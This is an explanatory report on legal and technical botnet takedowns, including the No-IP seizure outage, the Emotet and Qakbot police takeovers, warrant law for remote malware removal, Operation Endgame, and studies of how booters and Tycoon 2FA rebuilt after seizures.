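Seizing a domain through its registry doesn't work if the malware connects to an IP address, or if the domain has a country-code ending whose registry refuses to act. The remaining option is to have internet providers block their customers' connections to the address or domain, as in the ZeroAccess case.

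### The No-IP outage

The worst known mistake in a botnet seizure happened in June 2014 and involved No-IP, a company in Reno, Nevada. No-IP gives people a fixed name for a computer whose numerical address keeps changing, as it often does on a home connection. Its customers, about 18 million in all, used these names to watch security cameras, run small websites or reach an office computer from home.

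Two families of malware, Bladabindi and Jenxcus, let an outsider control someone else's Windows computer. Many infected computers connected to their operators through domain names from No-IP, a dynamic DNS service. Richard Domingues Boscovich, a Microsoft lawyer, wrote that the company had detected the two families 7.4 million times in a year. When the malware used a dynamic DNS service, it was No-IP 93% of the time.

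Microsoft sued two alleged malware authors and Vitalwerks, No-IP's parent company. Microsoft wanted to block 18,472 subdomains, according to CRN's *Timeline Of Events In Microsoft's Malware-Related Seizure of No-IP's Domains*. But a registry can redirect only a whole domain, so the court put Microsoft in charge of 23 domains that also included millions of other people's subdomains.

Under the plan, Microsoft's name servers would send lookups for the listed subdomains to a sinkhole and let all others through. Microsoft had filtered 3322.org in much the same way two years earlier. It told the judge that traffic to other subdomains would continue "if there are any such sub-domains at all", according to court papers quoted by EFF.

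#### How the fault showed

No-IP's chief executive received the order by hand at home at 7 a.m. on Monday 30 June, and customers' names were already failing that morning. A No-IP manager told Krebs on Security (2014) that Microsoft had not raised its concerns with the company before then.

No-IP's customers generated billions of lookups a day. Even one billion a day is about 11,600 a second, and Microsoft's servers couldn't handle the load. Ullrich (2014), in *Microsoft No-IP Takedown*, suggested that Microsoft had overestimated its own cloud service. No-IP says the servers were misconfigured. Both explanations could be true, and Microsoft has only ever called the cause a "technical error".

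When a lookup got no answer, the customer's device was unreachable, even though it was working. No-IP counted nearly five million names out of service, belonging to 1.8 million customers. A dealer in network equipment told CRN that hundreds of its customers had trouble, including apartment complexes that relied on No-IP for security camera feeds. No-IP (2014) collected other cases, including a man who could no longer check on his ageing father by camera and a student whose newly published phone app stopped working and got bad reviews. It took the student almost a week to get an update through Apple's approval process.

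#### How Microsoft undid it

Microsoft first tried to repair the filter. On Tuesday it said it had restored all service as of 6 a.m. Pacific time, but No-IP said this was false. Benton Institute's *Microsoft admits to technical error in IP takeover, but No-IP still down* reported both claims.

On Wednesday, after hearing from No-IP's lawyers, Microsoft agreed to give the domains back without waiting for a court order. It then had to ask each registry to reverse the change. MacSurfer reports that at one point No-IP had 18 of the 23 domains back and was waiting for the .org registry to release the others, including the heavily used no-ip.org. By the end of the day No-IP had 22, and the last came back on Thursday. Because the reversal took up to 24 hours to spread, some customers may have been offline until Friday.

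#### What each side said

Microsoft argued that security companies had published many reports of abuse and that No-IP hadn't done enough about it. No-IP replied that its staff answered abuse reports within 24 hours and that a phone call would have been enough. In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *Dangerous Ruling*, it said it had an open line to Microsoft executives.

Most of the evidence favours No-IP. The company found just over 2,000 of the listed names still active on the day of the seizure, so nearly nine in ten may already have been out of use. No-IP said it had banned many of them itself. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, told Krebs on Security that No-IP had always responded well to researchers and police. Still, 2,000 active names is a serious problem, and some had escaped No-IP's checks.

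The two companies settled on 9 July. Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly been involved, and they agreed to disable the malicious subdomains permanently. Their statement also said that Vitalwerks took "immediate corrective action" after seeing the evidence, and that this helped Microsoft identify victims. This undermines the argument for keeping the case secret from Vitalwerks, because Microsoft could have shown it the same evidence in June and probably got the same help. Microsoft did have good reason to hide the case from the malware's operators.

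EFF called the seizure 99.6% overbroad, but it also acknowledged that the botnets had gone down and praised Microsoft for reversing course quickly. Microsoft eventually won a $750,000 judgment against the two men, according to Courthouse News. Microsoft's catalogue of its cases describes the operation as a success and leaves out the outage. The catalogue doesn't mention any problems with the 3322.org filter either, but given that omission, this is weak evidence that there were none.

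### Checks that would have caught it

In March 2012, ICANN published a checklist for people who draft seizure orders. It covered practical questions such as whether to move a domain to another registrar, but a reader complained that it left out collateral damage, Domain Name Wire reports. ICANN addressed this in January 2013 with *The Value of Assessing Collateral Damage Before Requesting a Domain Seizure*, which offers questions to ask beforehand, because several seizures in the previous year had hurt legitimate site owners and even other investigators.

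The simplest check is to look up every name on the list again just before filing, and once more before the seizure. In the No-IP case, this should have shown Microsoft that most of its targets were already gone. A list of 2,000 names would also have made it harder to justify taking over 23 entire domains.

The plaintiff should estimate in its sworn evidence how many innocent people use each domain. No-IP's business was giving subdomains to the public, so Microsoft had no good reason to suggest that there might be no legitimate ones. If the judge had seen a figure in the millions, she could have asked what would happen to those people if the filter failed.

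Any company that plans to filter traffic also has to show that it can handle the volume. Microsoft could have tested its name servers without alerting anyone outside the company by sending them several billion artificial lookups a day and measuring how many they answered. However, the test would have needed a realistic estimate of No-IP's traffic, and No-IP was the obvious source.

That is a strong reason to tell an innocent provider in advance, as EFF recommends. The court can order the provider to keep the case secret. If No-IP had been told, it could have pointed the malicious names to Microsoft's sinkhole itself and left the rest alone, without transferring any domains. A plaintiff who believes a provider is working with the criminals should have to give the judge specific evidence, not just a record of slow replies to complaints.

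Finally, someone has to watch for harm after the switch. Before the seizure, Microsoft could have picked a few hundred harmless No-IP names and set up a program to look them up every minute from several countries. If lookups for a large share of them had started failing, Microsoft would have known within minutes. It would also have needed a contact on duty at each registry and permission in the order to reverse the change at once. Some customers would still have lost service for up to a day while the correction spread, but Microsoft would not have spent two days trying to fix the filter before giving the domains back.

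## Police takeovers of whole botnets: Emotet and Qakbot

Seizing a botnet's domains and servers stops new commands but leaves the malware on every infected computer. Police went further against Emotet in January 2021 and Qakbot in August 2023. They took over the operators' command system and used it to send infected computers a file that disabled or removed the malware. Those computers belonged to victims, so police needed legal authority beyond an ordinary seizure order.

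### Emotet: two years of preparation

Emotet appeared in 2014 as malware that stole banking details. Its operators later turned it into a service for other criminals, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). They emailed Word documents disguised as invoices, shipping notices or information about Covid-19. If the recipient let the document run its hidden code, Emotet installed itself, and the operators could sell access to the computer. Buyers then installed other malware, such as Trickbot, or ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

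The American investigation began with a North Carolina school district. In 2017 Emotet disabled the district's network for about two weeks, at a cost of more than $1.4 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021) recounts that Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, had been investigating Emotet since August 2018. They found Emotet servers in Germany, and the data on them led to more servers in other European countries. The BKA had to request the data on those servers through mutual legal assistance, the formal process by which one country's authorities ask another's for evidence.

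Dutch police opened their own case in July 2019 after a warning from the American authorities. Two members of their high-tech crime team later described the operation to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine. The team tapped the traffic of some command servers and worked with Cryptolaemus, a group of security specialists who tracked Emotet. The specialists signed confidentiality agreements. Police shared what they saw passing between the servers, and the specialists explained how the malware worked.

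By April 2020 the investigators had a good map of the network. Emotet was three botnets, known as epochs, each with its own victims, servers and encryption keys. A computer in one epoch couldn't communicate with another epoch's servers, so if police had captured only one epoch, the operators would still have had the other two.

The network had several hundred servers, which did different jobs:

- Some controlled the infected computers and handled the data stolen from them.
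- Some spread the malware to new victims. These were typically hacked web servers whose owners seemed unaware of the problem.
- Some served the criminals who rented access.
- Some kept police and security companies at a distance.

The Dutch team could often see that a company was in danger. Ransomware usually arrived some time after the first infection, so a warning could prevent an attack, but it could also expose the investigation. The team decided to warn victims as quickly as possible through covert channels. From April 2020 it also sent details of Emotet threats to Interpol, at first monthly and later every two weeks.

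### Taking control from inside

Until September 2020, Dutch police could only watch Emotet, because their power to enter computers applied only in the Netherlands and the servers they most wanted were in Russia. Then Emotet's operators moved two of their three command servers to the Netherlands. In an operation involving dozens of police specialists, Dutch officers entered the servers remotely at night, when the operators were less active. They could then see how the operators started new campaigns, stole login details and ran the rest of the network.

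The BKA gave a different account of how police gained access, crediting measures in Ukraine, where authorities took control of the infrastructure from a suspected operator. Both accounts could be true, because one of the three command servers had not moved to the Netherlands.

The Dutch and German police built a replacement command system, and the takeover then had five steps:

1. The Dutch team locked the operators out of the servers.
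2. Police replaced the Emotet malware on the servers with a file of their own.
3. Infected computers downloaded the file during an update that the operators had already programmed.
4. The file changed the malware's settings so that it could contact only the police system.
5. Police took the old command servers offline.

Police didn't have to break into each infected computer, because the computers fetched their own updates. Investigators identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and mid-January 2021, including more than 45,000 in the United States.

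On 26 January 2021 German authorities seized 17 servers, and authorities in the Netherlands, Lithuania and Ukraine seized others at Germany's request. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Canada also took part. The FBI told more than 20 American hosting providers that hackers had compromised over 45 IP addresses on their networks. It also alerted authorities in more than 50 countries to hundreds of other addresses.

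The German case had been open for 29 months and the Dutch case for 18 when DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021) described a two-year investigation. Only about four of those months came after the operators moved their servers to the Netherlands.

### The removal in April

The file that police sent in January cut Emotet off from its operators but left any other malware on the computer. According to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, the file also contained a command to uninstall Emotet at 1 p.m. on 25 April 2021, by each computer's own clock. The BKA led the removal, and a Europol spokesperson said Europol was not involved.

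The three-month wait gave the authorities time to find victims. Infected computers kept contacting the police system, which recorded their addresses. The BKA sent these to Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, which asked internet providers to warn their customers. National response teams in other countries received information too. The warnings gave owners a reason to check for other malware that Emotet had installed. If police had removed Emotet on the first day, many owners might never have learned that their computers had been infected.

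Police had less success with the operators. The Dutch officers told Computable that Ukrainian authorities had searched homes but that there had been no arrests yet. However, Wilde and Landi (2024) write in *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime* that the coalition arrested several members of the group. The officers' account is probably more reliable on events up to early 2021, because they worked on the case. Emotet returned after almost a year, which European participants counted as a success because they had expected it to return within months.

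### Qakbot: the FBI sends an uninstaller

Qakbot had been around since 2008 and did a similar job for ransomware groups, including Conti and REvil. In August 2023 the United States, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Romania and Latvia took action against it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports more than 700,000 infected computers, including more than 200,000 in the United States.

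The FBI redirected Qakbot's traffic to servers it controlled, as Wilde and Landi explain. Those servers sent infected computers a command to download a file that uninstalled the malware and disconnected the computers from the botnet. This was simpler than the Emotet operation, in which the disabled malware stayed on victims' computers for three months.

Dutch police also seized 22 servers in the Netherlands and identified 7.6 billion stolen credentials, such as email addresses and login details, according to NL Times (2023). They set up a website where people could check whether their own were included. The Justice Department seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency that criminals had extorted, TechYes reports. Even so, Qakbot began to reappear within months.

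### The remote-search warrant

The FBI's authority to change software on American computers came from a rule about where investigators can apply for a warrant. Until 2016, a judge could generally authorise a search only within their own district. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department asked for a change in 2013 because a large botnet might have victims in all 94 federal districts. Getting 94 warrants and executing them simultaneously would have been impossible in practice.

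A case unrelated to botnets added to the pressure. In 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a website that distributed child sexual abuse material, and sent visitors' computers software that revealed their location. Edgar (2024) notes in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices* that several courts found the FBI's warrant invalid because it reached computers outside the judge's district. They generally still admitted the evidence because the FBI had acted in good faith.

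The 2016 amendment, Rule 41(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, removed that obstacle. Part (A) covers computers whose location someone has hidden by technical means. Part (B), which covers botnets, applies to investigations under 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(5), the part of the hacking law on damage to computers. The damaged computers must be in at least five districts, and an infected computer counts as damaged.

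The judge must also sit in a district where activities related to the crime may have taken place. The rule then allows investigators to use remote access to search storage media and to "seize or copy" the information on them. It doesn't mention installing or deleting software. To bring these actions under the rule, the government treats malware as property used in a crime, which investigators may seize, and treats deletion as a form of seizure.

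#### What the Qakbot operation allowed and forbade

The court authorisation let the FBI deliver the uninstaller through Qakbot's own connections. But the operation covered only malware that the Qakbot operators had installed, not other malware already on the computer, even if criminals had used Qakbot to install it. A company could therefore have Qakbot removed in August and still suffer a ransomware attack through another program.

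The limit makes the operation easier to defend, because agents had no reason to look through the owner's documents, but it also makes it less useful to the victim. The authorities had set the same limit for Emotet, and the Justice Department said that operation did not extend to information belonging to the computers' owners and users.

#### Telling the owners

Investigators who search a house normally leave a copy of the warrant. For a remote search, they only have to make reasonable efforts to reach the person whose computer they searched, and they can do so electronically. In practice, the FBI has posted notices on its website, and prosecutors have asked internet providers to tell affected customers.

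Prosecutors often ask the judge to let them delay the notice, generally for no more than 30 days, because it could alert the operators. They also ask for permission to act at any hour, since the operators decide when a botnet is active. The Congressional Research Service links to an August 2023 application, apparently the one for Qakbot, as an example of such requests.

### Dutch and German powers

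Dutch police entered the Emotet servers under the Computer Crime Act III, which took effect in 2019. Article 126nba, which the act added to the Code of Criminal Procedure, lets police secretly enter a computer during a criminal investigation. The suspected crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, and police have wider powers if the maximum is eight years or more. They can use this access to gather evidence or to make data inaccessible. The power to make data inaccessible suits a takeover because police had to stop the operators from using their own malware.

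The legal basis was less clear in Germany. The BKA was investigating commercial computer fraud, a crime for which German law has allowed police hacking since 2017, according to Wilde and Landi. That power covers searching a suspect's computer for evidence, but less clearly covers changing the settings of malware on a victim's computer. German critics argued that the BKA had probably exceeded its powers. A later bill in the Bundestag would give the BKA and the Federal Police "clear powers" to repel cyberattacks, which suggests that its drafters thought the existing law left some doubt.

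The US and European operations also depended on each other. European police put the replacement Emotet file on servers in their own countries, but computers in the United States downloaded it, so the American authorities obtained warrants under Rule 41. Qakbot presented the reverse problem, because about 500,000 of the infected computers were outside the United States, where an American warrant has no legal force by itself. Six other governments cooperated, which helped, but a botnet of that size probably had victims in many more countries. Wilde and Landi note that it isn't clear how far democratic governments will tolerate foreign police, even friendly ones, working on computers in their territory.

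### Changing software on strangers' computers

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Zeitlin (2015), in *Botnet Takedowns and the Fourth Amendment*, argues that it leaves police more freedom to remove malware than they had used up to then:

- An owner has no possessory interest in malware, meaning no right to keep it that the law would protect. Modifying or removing it is therefore not a seizure.
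- If the removal damages the computer by accident, that will rarely count as a seizure either, because the police didn't intend it.
- Sending a command is not a search unless the computer sends information back to the police.

Under Zeitlin's theory, police could send a simple uninstall command without a warrant, but they would need one to copy data from the computer. However, deleting malware remotely requires running code on the owner's machine, and the owner has an interest in what runs there. An uninstaller that crashed a hospital's computers would harm the hospital even if police had meant to touch only the malware. In the main cases since then, prosecutors have asked for warrants instead of relying on this theory.

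#### The Exchange servers

The removal of web shells in 2021 drew wider attention to the question. Hafnium, a Chinese hacking group, had used previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, which companies use to run their email. The hackers left small programs called web shells on the servers so that they could return and give commands. Microsoft released a patch, but many server owners didn't install it.

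The FBI obtained a warrant covering hundreds of American computers. It then sent a command through each web shell that made the server delete only the web shell itself, which the FBI identified by its exact file path. An outside expert had checked beforehand that the method wouldn't affect legitimate functions. The FBI told the owners only afterwards, and they still had to install the patch, since removing a web shell doesn't repair the flaw that let the hackers in.

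James Dempsey, a legal scholar, wrote that the government had "crossed a Rubicon" by entering the computers of people it didn't suspect of anything. April Falcon Doss defended the operation by comparing web shells to armed bombs that criminals had planted on private property in several states. In her analogy, the FBI would go in and disarm the bombs if the owners couldn't easily find them.

The comparison works best when the danger is immediate and the owner can't act, and less well when the owner of an infected computer would fix it after a phone call. The Justice Department's own guidelines likewise advise against using a warrant when a less intrusive method is available, unless investigators need to act immediately to prevent injury to people or property.

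The debate resumed in 2022, when the FBI removed the Cyclops Blink malware from hacked firewall devices. In CyberScoop's *DOJ's Sandworm operation raises questions about how far feds can go*, the former prosecutor Shoba Pillay says the warrant settles the privacy concerns for her. She thinks the harder question is whether the government should enter private computers and delete things without telling the owners. Scott Shackelford, a law professor, worries that police elsewhere will copy the practice and go further.

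#### Edgar's objections

Edgar, a former White House privacy official, supports removing malware but thinks a search warrant is the wrong way to authorise it. He examines an operation against Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that hid behind hundreds of American home and office routers. Prosecutors obtained four almost identical warrants from federal judges in Houston and permission to delay notice for up to 60 days. The FBI then used the malware's own command system to make it delete itself.

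A warrant normally helps police investigate a suspect. Edgar points out that in this case the devices belonged to victims, and the hackers were unlikely to appear in court. The warrant's real purpose was to protect computers. The judge only had to decide whether there was probable cause, not whether the operation would work or what might happen if it went wrong.

Edgar also sees a resemblance to general warrants, which let British officials search colonial homes without naming a particular place. The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. A warrant for every router with a certain infection doesn't identify the routers' owners or locations, because neither the FBI nor the judge knows them.

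Edgar's larger fear is that prosecutors could extend the same reasoning beyond malware. If illegal code on a private computer is property that the government may seize, they could one day ask to delete file-sharing programs or encryption software. The present rule doesn't allow this, but the judiciary has already widened it once, and Edgar thinks it could do so again.

#### The government's answers

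The government replies that its warrants are specific enough because they identify the code and the kind of device, even when they cover many devices. It also argues that the malware is a lawful target because criminals designed it and used it to commit crimes. The Cyclops Blink warrant did not let agents view or retrieve the owners' content, and the FBI tested its method on the Volt Typhoon routers to confirm that they would keep working normally.

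The results so far support the government. Edgar accepts that the operations have been valuable and apparently harmless, and Pillay had heard of no problems with earlier takedowns. Voluntary clean-ups also have limits. Edgar notes that many American computers still had Coreflood after internet providers warned their customers.

But a good record doesn't resolve the objection about judges, who can't refuse a warrant on the grounds that the uninstaller needs more testing. The Qakbot operation was more intrusive than the stop command in the Coreflood case, yet the judge had less to decide in approving the warrant than the Coreflood judge had in granting the injunction.

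Edgar wants Congress to pass a law specifically for removing malware. It would apply only to hijacked devices and forbid the government from interfering with their normal functions or copying anything else. Judges could ask for independent technical advice, and the government would have to audit each operation and report any mistakes to the court.

The technical advice would be the most useful part. Microsoft's assurances to the judge in the No-IP case show how badly a plan can turn out when the judge hears only one side describe it, and the FBI has shown that it can consult an outside expert without losing secrecy. A law should also specify who pays if an uninstaller breaks something. Wilde and Landi write that it is unclear whether governments would be liable, and under Zeitlin's theory the computer's owner might not have a Fourth Amendment claim either.

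### Operation Endgame

After Emotet and Qakbot, European and American authorities made this kind of cooperation permanent. Operation Endgame began by combining seven investigations into different suspects and botnets, according to Computable. Eurojust has supported the operation since 2022, before the Qakbot takedown.

Each country in Endgame acts under its own law, and the operation itself has no police powers. Europol shares information among the police forces, analyses malware and helps trace servers and money. Eurojust plans the action weeks with prosecutors and gives them a channel for legal questions. The operation concentrates on malware that gives criminals their first access to a computer, because ransomware gangs and other buyers depend on that access.

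The main rounds are below. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Round | Targets | Countries | Servers | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SystemBC, Bumblebee, SmokeLoader, Pikabot, Trickbot | 7 | More than 100 | 1,300 |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 10 | – | – |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 8 | 326 | 142 |
| November 2026 | StealC, Gootloader, CastleRAT | 9 | 235 | 257 |

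heise online's *Operation Endgame* reports the figures for the first round, which also produced ten international arrest warrants and four arrests, according to *10 international arrest warrants, 4 arrests*. Police also used a website to address suspects directly and invite criminals and witnesses to get in touch. The second round in the table, which Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025) describes, ended a network that had infected hundreds of thousands of computers.

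The server and domain counts don't show which round did the most damage, since one command server can matter more than a hundred hacked websites. StealC was targeted twice in five months.

#### Cleaning hacked websites

Police also changed what they cleaned in the two rounds of 2026. SocGholish spread through hacked websites, so cutting off its command servers alone would have left those sites dangerous. Hackread's *Operation Endgame Disrupts SocGholish Malware Infrastructure* (2026) reports that police took down more than 100 command servers and that the operation cleaned nearly 15,000 websites. Many ran WordPress, a program for managing websites. Canadian police led their country's part of the work, according to the RCMP's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* (2026).

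Cleaning a site is better for its owner than switching off the domain, because the site stays online. But cleaning doesn't necessarily fix the weak password or outdated software that let the hackers in, and they can come back unless the owner fixes the problem.

#### Gootloader

The Justice Department used the same approach against Gootloader. Its operators tricked people into downloading the malware, added their computers to a botnet, and used the botnet to infect other computers. They then sold access to those computers to ransomware gangs. The department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports at least 25,000 infected computers since 2018. The 44 known American ransomware victims lost about $28.8 million, an average of roughly $650,000 each.

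The department cleaned more than 100 servers, including hacked WordPress sites. Courts authorised the operation through warrants, which became public in the week of the announcement on 12 November 2026. Prosecutors in Colorado worked on the case with the FBI and investigators from the army and the Department of War.

Those servers are separate from the 25,000 infected computers. Shadowserver helped internet providers and national response teams find infected systems, notify the victims and support the clean-up. This approach takes longer than sending an uninstaller, but it leaves the decision to the owner and can uncover malware that an uninstaller would miss.

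In the wider round, police disabled more than 100 StealC servers (Greig, 2026, *DOJ*) and recovered 6.4 million stolen credentials (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). Those credentials may still work after the malware is gone. The Dutch police advise victims to change the passwords for every account they have used on the infected device, even if they receive a notification about only one.

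### What police can do that a plaintiff can't

A company with a civil order can take domains and have servers disconnected, but in most countries it can't lawfully hack into a server to see how a botnet works. The Dutch police had access to Emotet's command servers for about four months before the takedown. They learned which other servers were important and prepared a file that infected computers would accept. A civil plaintiff would usually have to identify the servers without that access, and couldn't be sure that its list was complete.

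Police can also search homes, arrest suspects and seize money. They can act under the laws of several countries on the same day. If the law allows it, they can also put their own software on victims' computers. Companies with the skill to do this still have good reason not to, because they could be liable for any damage.

Companies still contribute a great deal to these takeovers, and they often see new malware first. In September 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice worked with the security firm CrowdStrike and Shadowserver to disrupt Sality, an old botnet that still had more than 15,000 infected systems connected (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). Shadowserver began contacting the systems' owners through internet providers. The Record reports that Sality's operator is still at large.

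Using these powers can take much longer than a civil suit. Microsoft got its first order against Amadey and StealC a day after suing, but a request for legal assistance from another country can take months or years, and the Dutch officers said that some requests get no result. The investigators of Emotet had a good map of the network in April 2020 but did not act until January 2021. They might have waited longer if the operators had not moved their servers out of Russia.

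The botnet continues to harm victims while police prepare to take it over. Police can warn some victims early, but only those they can identify and reach. A long investigation also takes up scarce staff. The Dutch high-tech crime team had 160 members in early 2021, and the police had more than 50 unfilled technology jobs.

Endgame lets several investigations run at once, though it can't make any one of them much faster. Prosecutors who have worked together since 2022 don't have to set up a new partnership for every target, and evidence from one server can help with the next case. This is probably why the coalition could carry out two large rounds in 2026, only five months apart, when the Emotet takedown alone had taken more than two years.

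## How often targets rebuild

A target can recover by one measure but not by another. A booter, a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, may reopen the next day under a new domain with only a fifth of its old visitors. Attacks may still continue as before because its customers have switched to another booter. A botnet's malware remains on infected computers even after the botnet has lost every command server. Anyone who calls a takedown a success or a failure therefore needs to specify whether they counted working domains, visitors, attacks or infected machines.

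### The booter seizures of 2022 and 2023

Booters provide the best evidence, because researchers started collecting data on them well before the police acted. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracks two rounds of seizures. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. On 5 May 2023, US authorities seized another 13 domains belonging to 11 booters.

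Some of the researchers had supported the operation by testing booters and ranking them by size. That gave them a reason to hope for good results, which makes their mostly disappointing findings easier to believe. Over two years, they visited 207 booters every Monday and recorded how many attacks each claimed to have carried out. They also watched the booters' Telegram channels for new addresses. The seized domains led to a warning page that the researchers hosted, so they could log each visit. For other domains, they used traffic estimates from Similarweb.

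#### Domains and visitors

After the first round of seizures, 25 of the 48 booters came back, with a median time of 19 hours. After the second round, all 11 came back, with a median time of 42 hours.

Nine of those 11 booters had already survived the first round, so the second result, which looks worse for the police, mostly reflects the most determined operators. Counting each booter once, 27 of 50 (54%) returned at least once. This is the closest figure to a true rebuild rate for any kind of takedown, because the researchers had the full list of targets and checked every one. It applies only to booters, which need little more than a website and some attack capacity, often rented from a larger booter.

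Operators also learned from the first round. The median time between registering a new domain and opening the site on it fell from eight hours to two. Companies in the United States had registered 88% of the domains in the first round but only 69% in the second. The samples are too small for a reliable statistical test of the return times.

Operators replaced their websites more easily than they won back customers. Before the first round of seizures, the targeted domains received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. Two weeks afterwards, the replacements received about 5,000, even though most kept nearly the same name and changed only the ending. Vu and colleagues put the loss at 80 to 90%, though the loss calculated from their rounded daily figures is about 75 to 80%. The replacements that opened after the second round had hardly any visitors.

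A few customers didn't notice the seizures. Months after the first round, one of them, probably a reseller, was still sending hundreds of automated attack requests a day to a domain the police had seized.

#### Attacks

Many booters use reflectors, which are misconfigured servers on other people's networks. The booter sends a reflector a small request with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the reflector sends a much larger reply to the victim. Two of the study's attack datasets, Hopscotch and AmpPot, come from decoy reflectors that record these requests. A third comes from NETSCOUT, a network security company whose customers share alerts when someone attacks them. The fourth adds up the weekly attack counts that the booters themselves report.

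The table compares weekly attacks before and after the first round. The last column converts the study's regression results into percentages. The regression estimates how far attacks fell below the number expected from the trend and the time of year.

| Data | Before | After | Simple fall | Fall after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
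| NETSCOUT, UDP attacks (the type reflectors produce) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| NETSCOUT, TCP attacks (mostly other types) | 300,000 | 240,000 | 20% | 1%, not significant |
| Booters' own claims | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

Vu and colleagues report a fall of 20 to 40% that lasted at most about six weeks. The second round had no significant effect in any dataset.

Christmas may explain part of even the first result. Police tend to seize booters in December because they expect more attacks while teenagers are at home playing games, but recorded attacks often dip at that time of year. The same regression shows falls of 37% in the Hopscotch data and 18% in NETSCOUT's UDP attacks at Christmas 2021, when police had made no comparable seizures. These falls are about as large as those a year later. The other two datasets show no significant dip in 2021, so the seizures probably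 did reduce attacks, but the researchers rightly treat their estimate as an upper limit.

Attacks recovered even though the seized booters had lost most of their visitors. The two largest booters, which claimed more than half of all attacks, survived both rounds. After an earlier round of seizures in 2018, a large booter had absorbed the lost business. This time the two largest did not, and new small booters seem to have opened to meet the demand.

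### The 2018 seizures seen from the victims' side

In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied the FBI's seizure of 15 booter domains on 19 December 2018. They bought attacks on their own network from four booters to learn what the traffic looked like. They then searched for the same patterns in records from two internet providers and a large exchange point, where networks pass traffic to each other.

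In the 30 days after the seizure, requests to one common type of reflector fell to 22.5% of their earlier level at the exchange point, and requests to another type fell to about 40% at one of the providers. But the researchers found no significant fall in the traffic that reflectors sent to victims, or in the number of systems under attack.

This casts doubt on part of the 2022 result, because Hopscotch and AmpPot also count requests to reflectors. They show the largest falls, while NETSCOUT, which gets its data from networks under attack, shows a much smaller one. Victims may have had less relief than a fall of 20 to 40% suggests. Kopp and colleagues could also have missed some relief, because they counted only victims of fairly large attacks that used one protocol and more than ten reflectors, and many booter attacks are small.

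Three days after the FBI seized its domain, one of the booters was already among the million most popular websites under a new domain name, which someone had registered six months earlier and left unused. The researchers could still log in with their old account, so the operator evidently still had the customer database.

### Conflicting figures on Tycoon 2FA

Several security companies were already tracking Tycoon 2FA when its domains were seized in March 2026. Their figures seem to contradict each other.

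CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* describes attacks on CrowdStrike customers' cloud accounts. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* (2026) counts phishing attempts against Microsoft users who sign in through Okta. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) counts emails linked to Tycoon2FA. ITPro's *Tycoon 2FA is down, but not out* reports that attacks counted by the email security company Barracuda fell by 77%. ThreatCluster's *Post-Tycoon 2FA Takedown* gives monthly totals that match this percentage.

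| Source | Before the seizure | March 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Level of early 2026 | 25% of that level on 4 and 5 March, then a full recovery | – |
| Okta | 885 attempts in the month before | 1,470 from the seizure to the end of the month | 631 in April |
| ThreatCluster | Over 9 million attacks a month | – | Just over 2 million a month |
| Microsoft | About 8.7 million emails in February | About 7.4 million | 1.2 million in June |

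Microsoft published percentage changes for February and March, and the totals in the table follow from those and its later figures.

The companies disagree less than they seem to, because they were mostly describing different months. Tycoon 2FA recovered in March. CrowdStrike found phishing pages on domains that had been active since 2025, and a server address that the service had used since at least January, so the seizure had missed part of the infrastructure. Okta saw the service using new hosting companies within one or two days. Even by Microsoft's count, emails fell by only 15% that month. They fell by another 22% in April and 74% in May.

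The largest fall came two months after the seizure, and nobody has fully explained it. One possible cause is that Tycoon 2FA lost the use of Cloudflare, which had made its pages harder for security companies to scan. Microsoft saw the service move most of its domains to other hosts in late March. If those hosts protected the pages less well, more of them would have failed, and customers may have left over the following weeks.

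Okta's figures need some caution because they are so small that one busy customer could account for the rise from 885 to 1,470. The service's activity among these users had also already fallen by over 90%, from 11,199 attempts in July 2025, before anyone seized a domain.

Elastic's *Detecting Tycoon 2FA AiTM attacks across Entra ID and Google Workspace* disputes the decline, calling Tycoon 2FA the most prolific kit of its type even after the takedown and noting that it still ranked first on a tracker run by the malware-analysis company ANY.RUN. The sources may disagree partly because they differ on what counts as Tycoon 2FA. According to SecurityWeek, Barracuda found that criminals were running their own cloned or modified copies of the code. A security product that recognises the code would count those copies, even if the original operators earned nothing from them.

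#### Where the customers went

A year before the seizure, Tycoon 2FA accounted for 89% of the rented phishing activity that Barracuda saw (*Threat Spotlight*, 2026). ThreatCluster reports that a competitor, Mamba 2FA, grew from nearly 8 million attacks a month to over 15 million. That gain of about 7 million is almost exactly what Tycoon 2FA lost. In this data, the takedown changed which service the criminals rented but hardly reduced the number of attacks.

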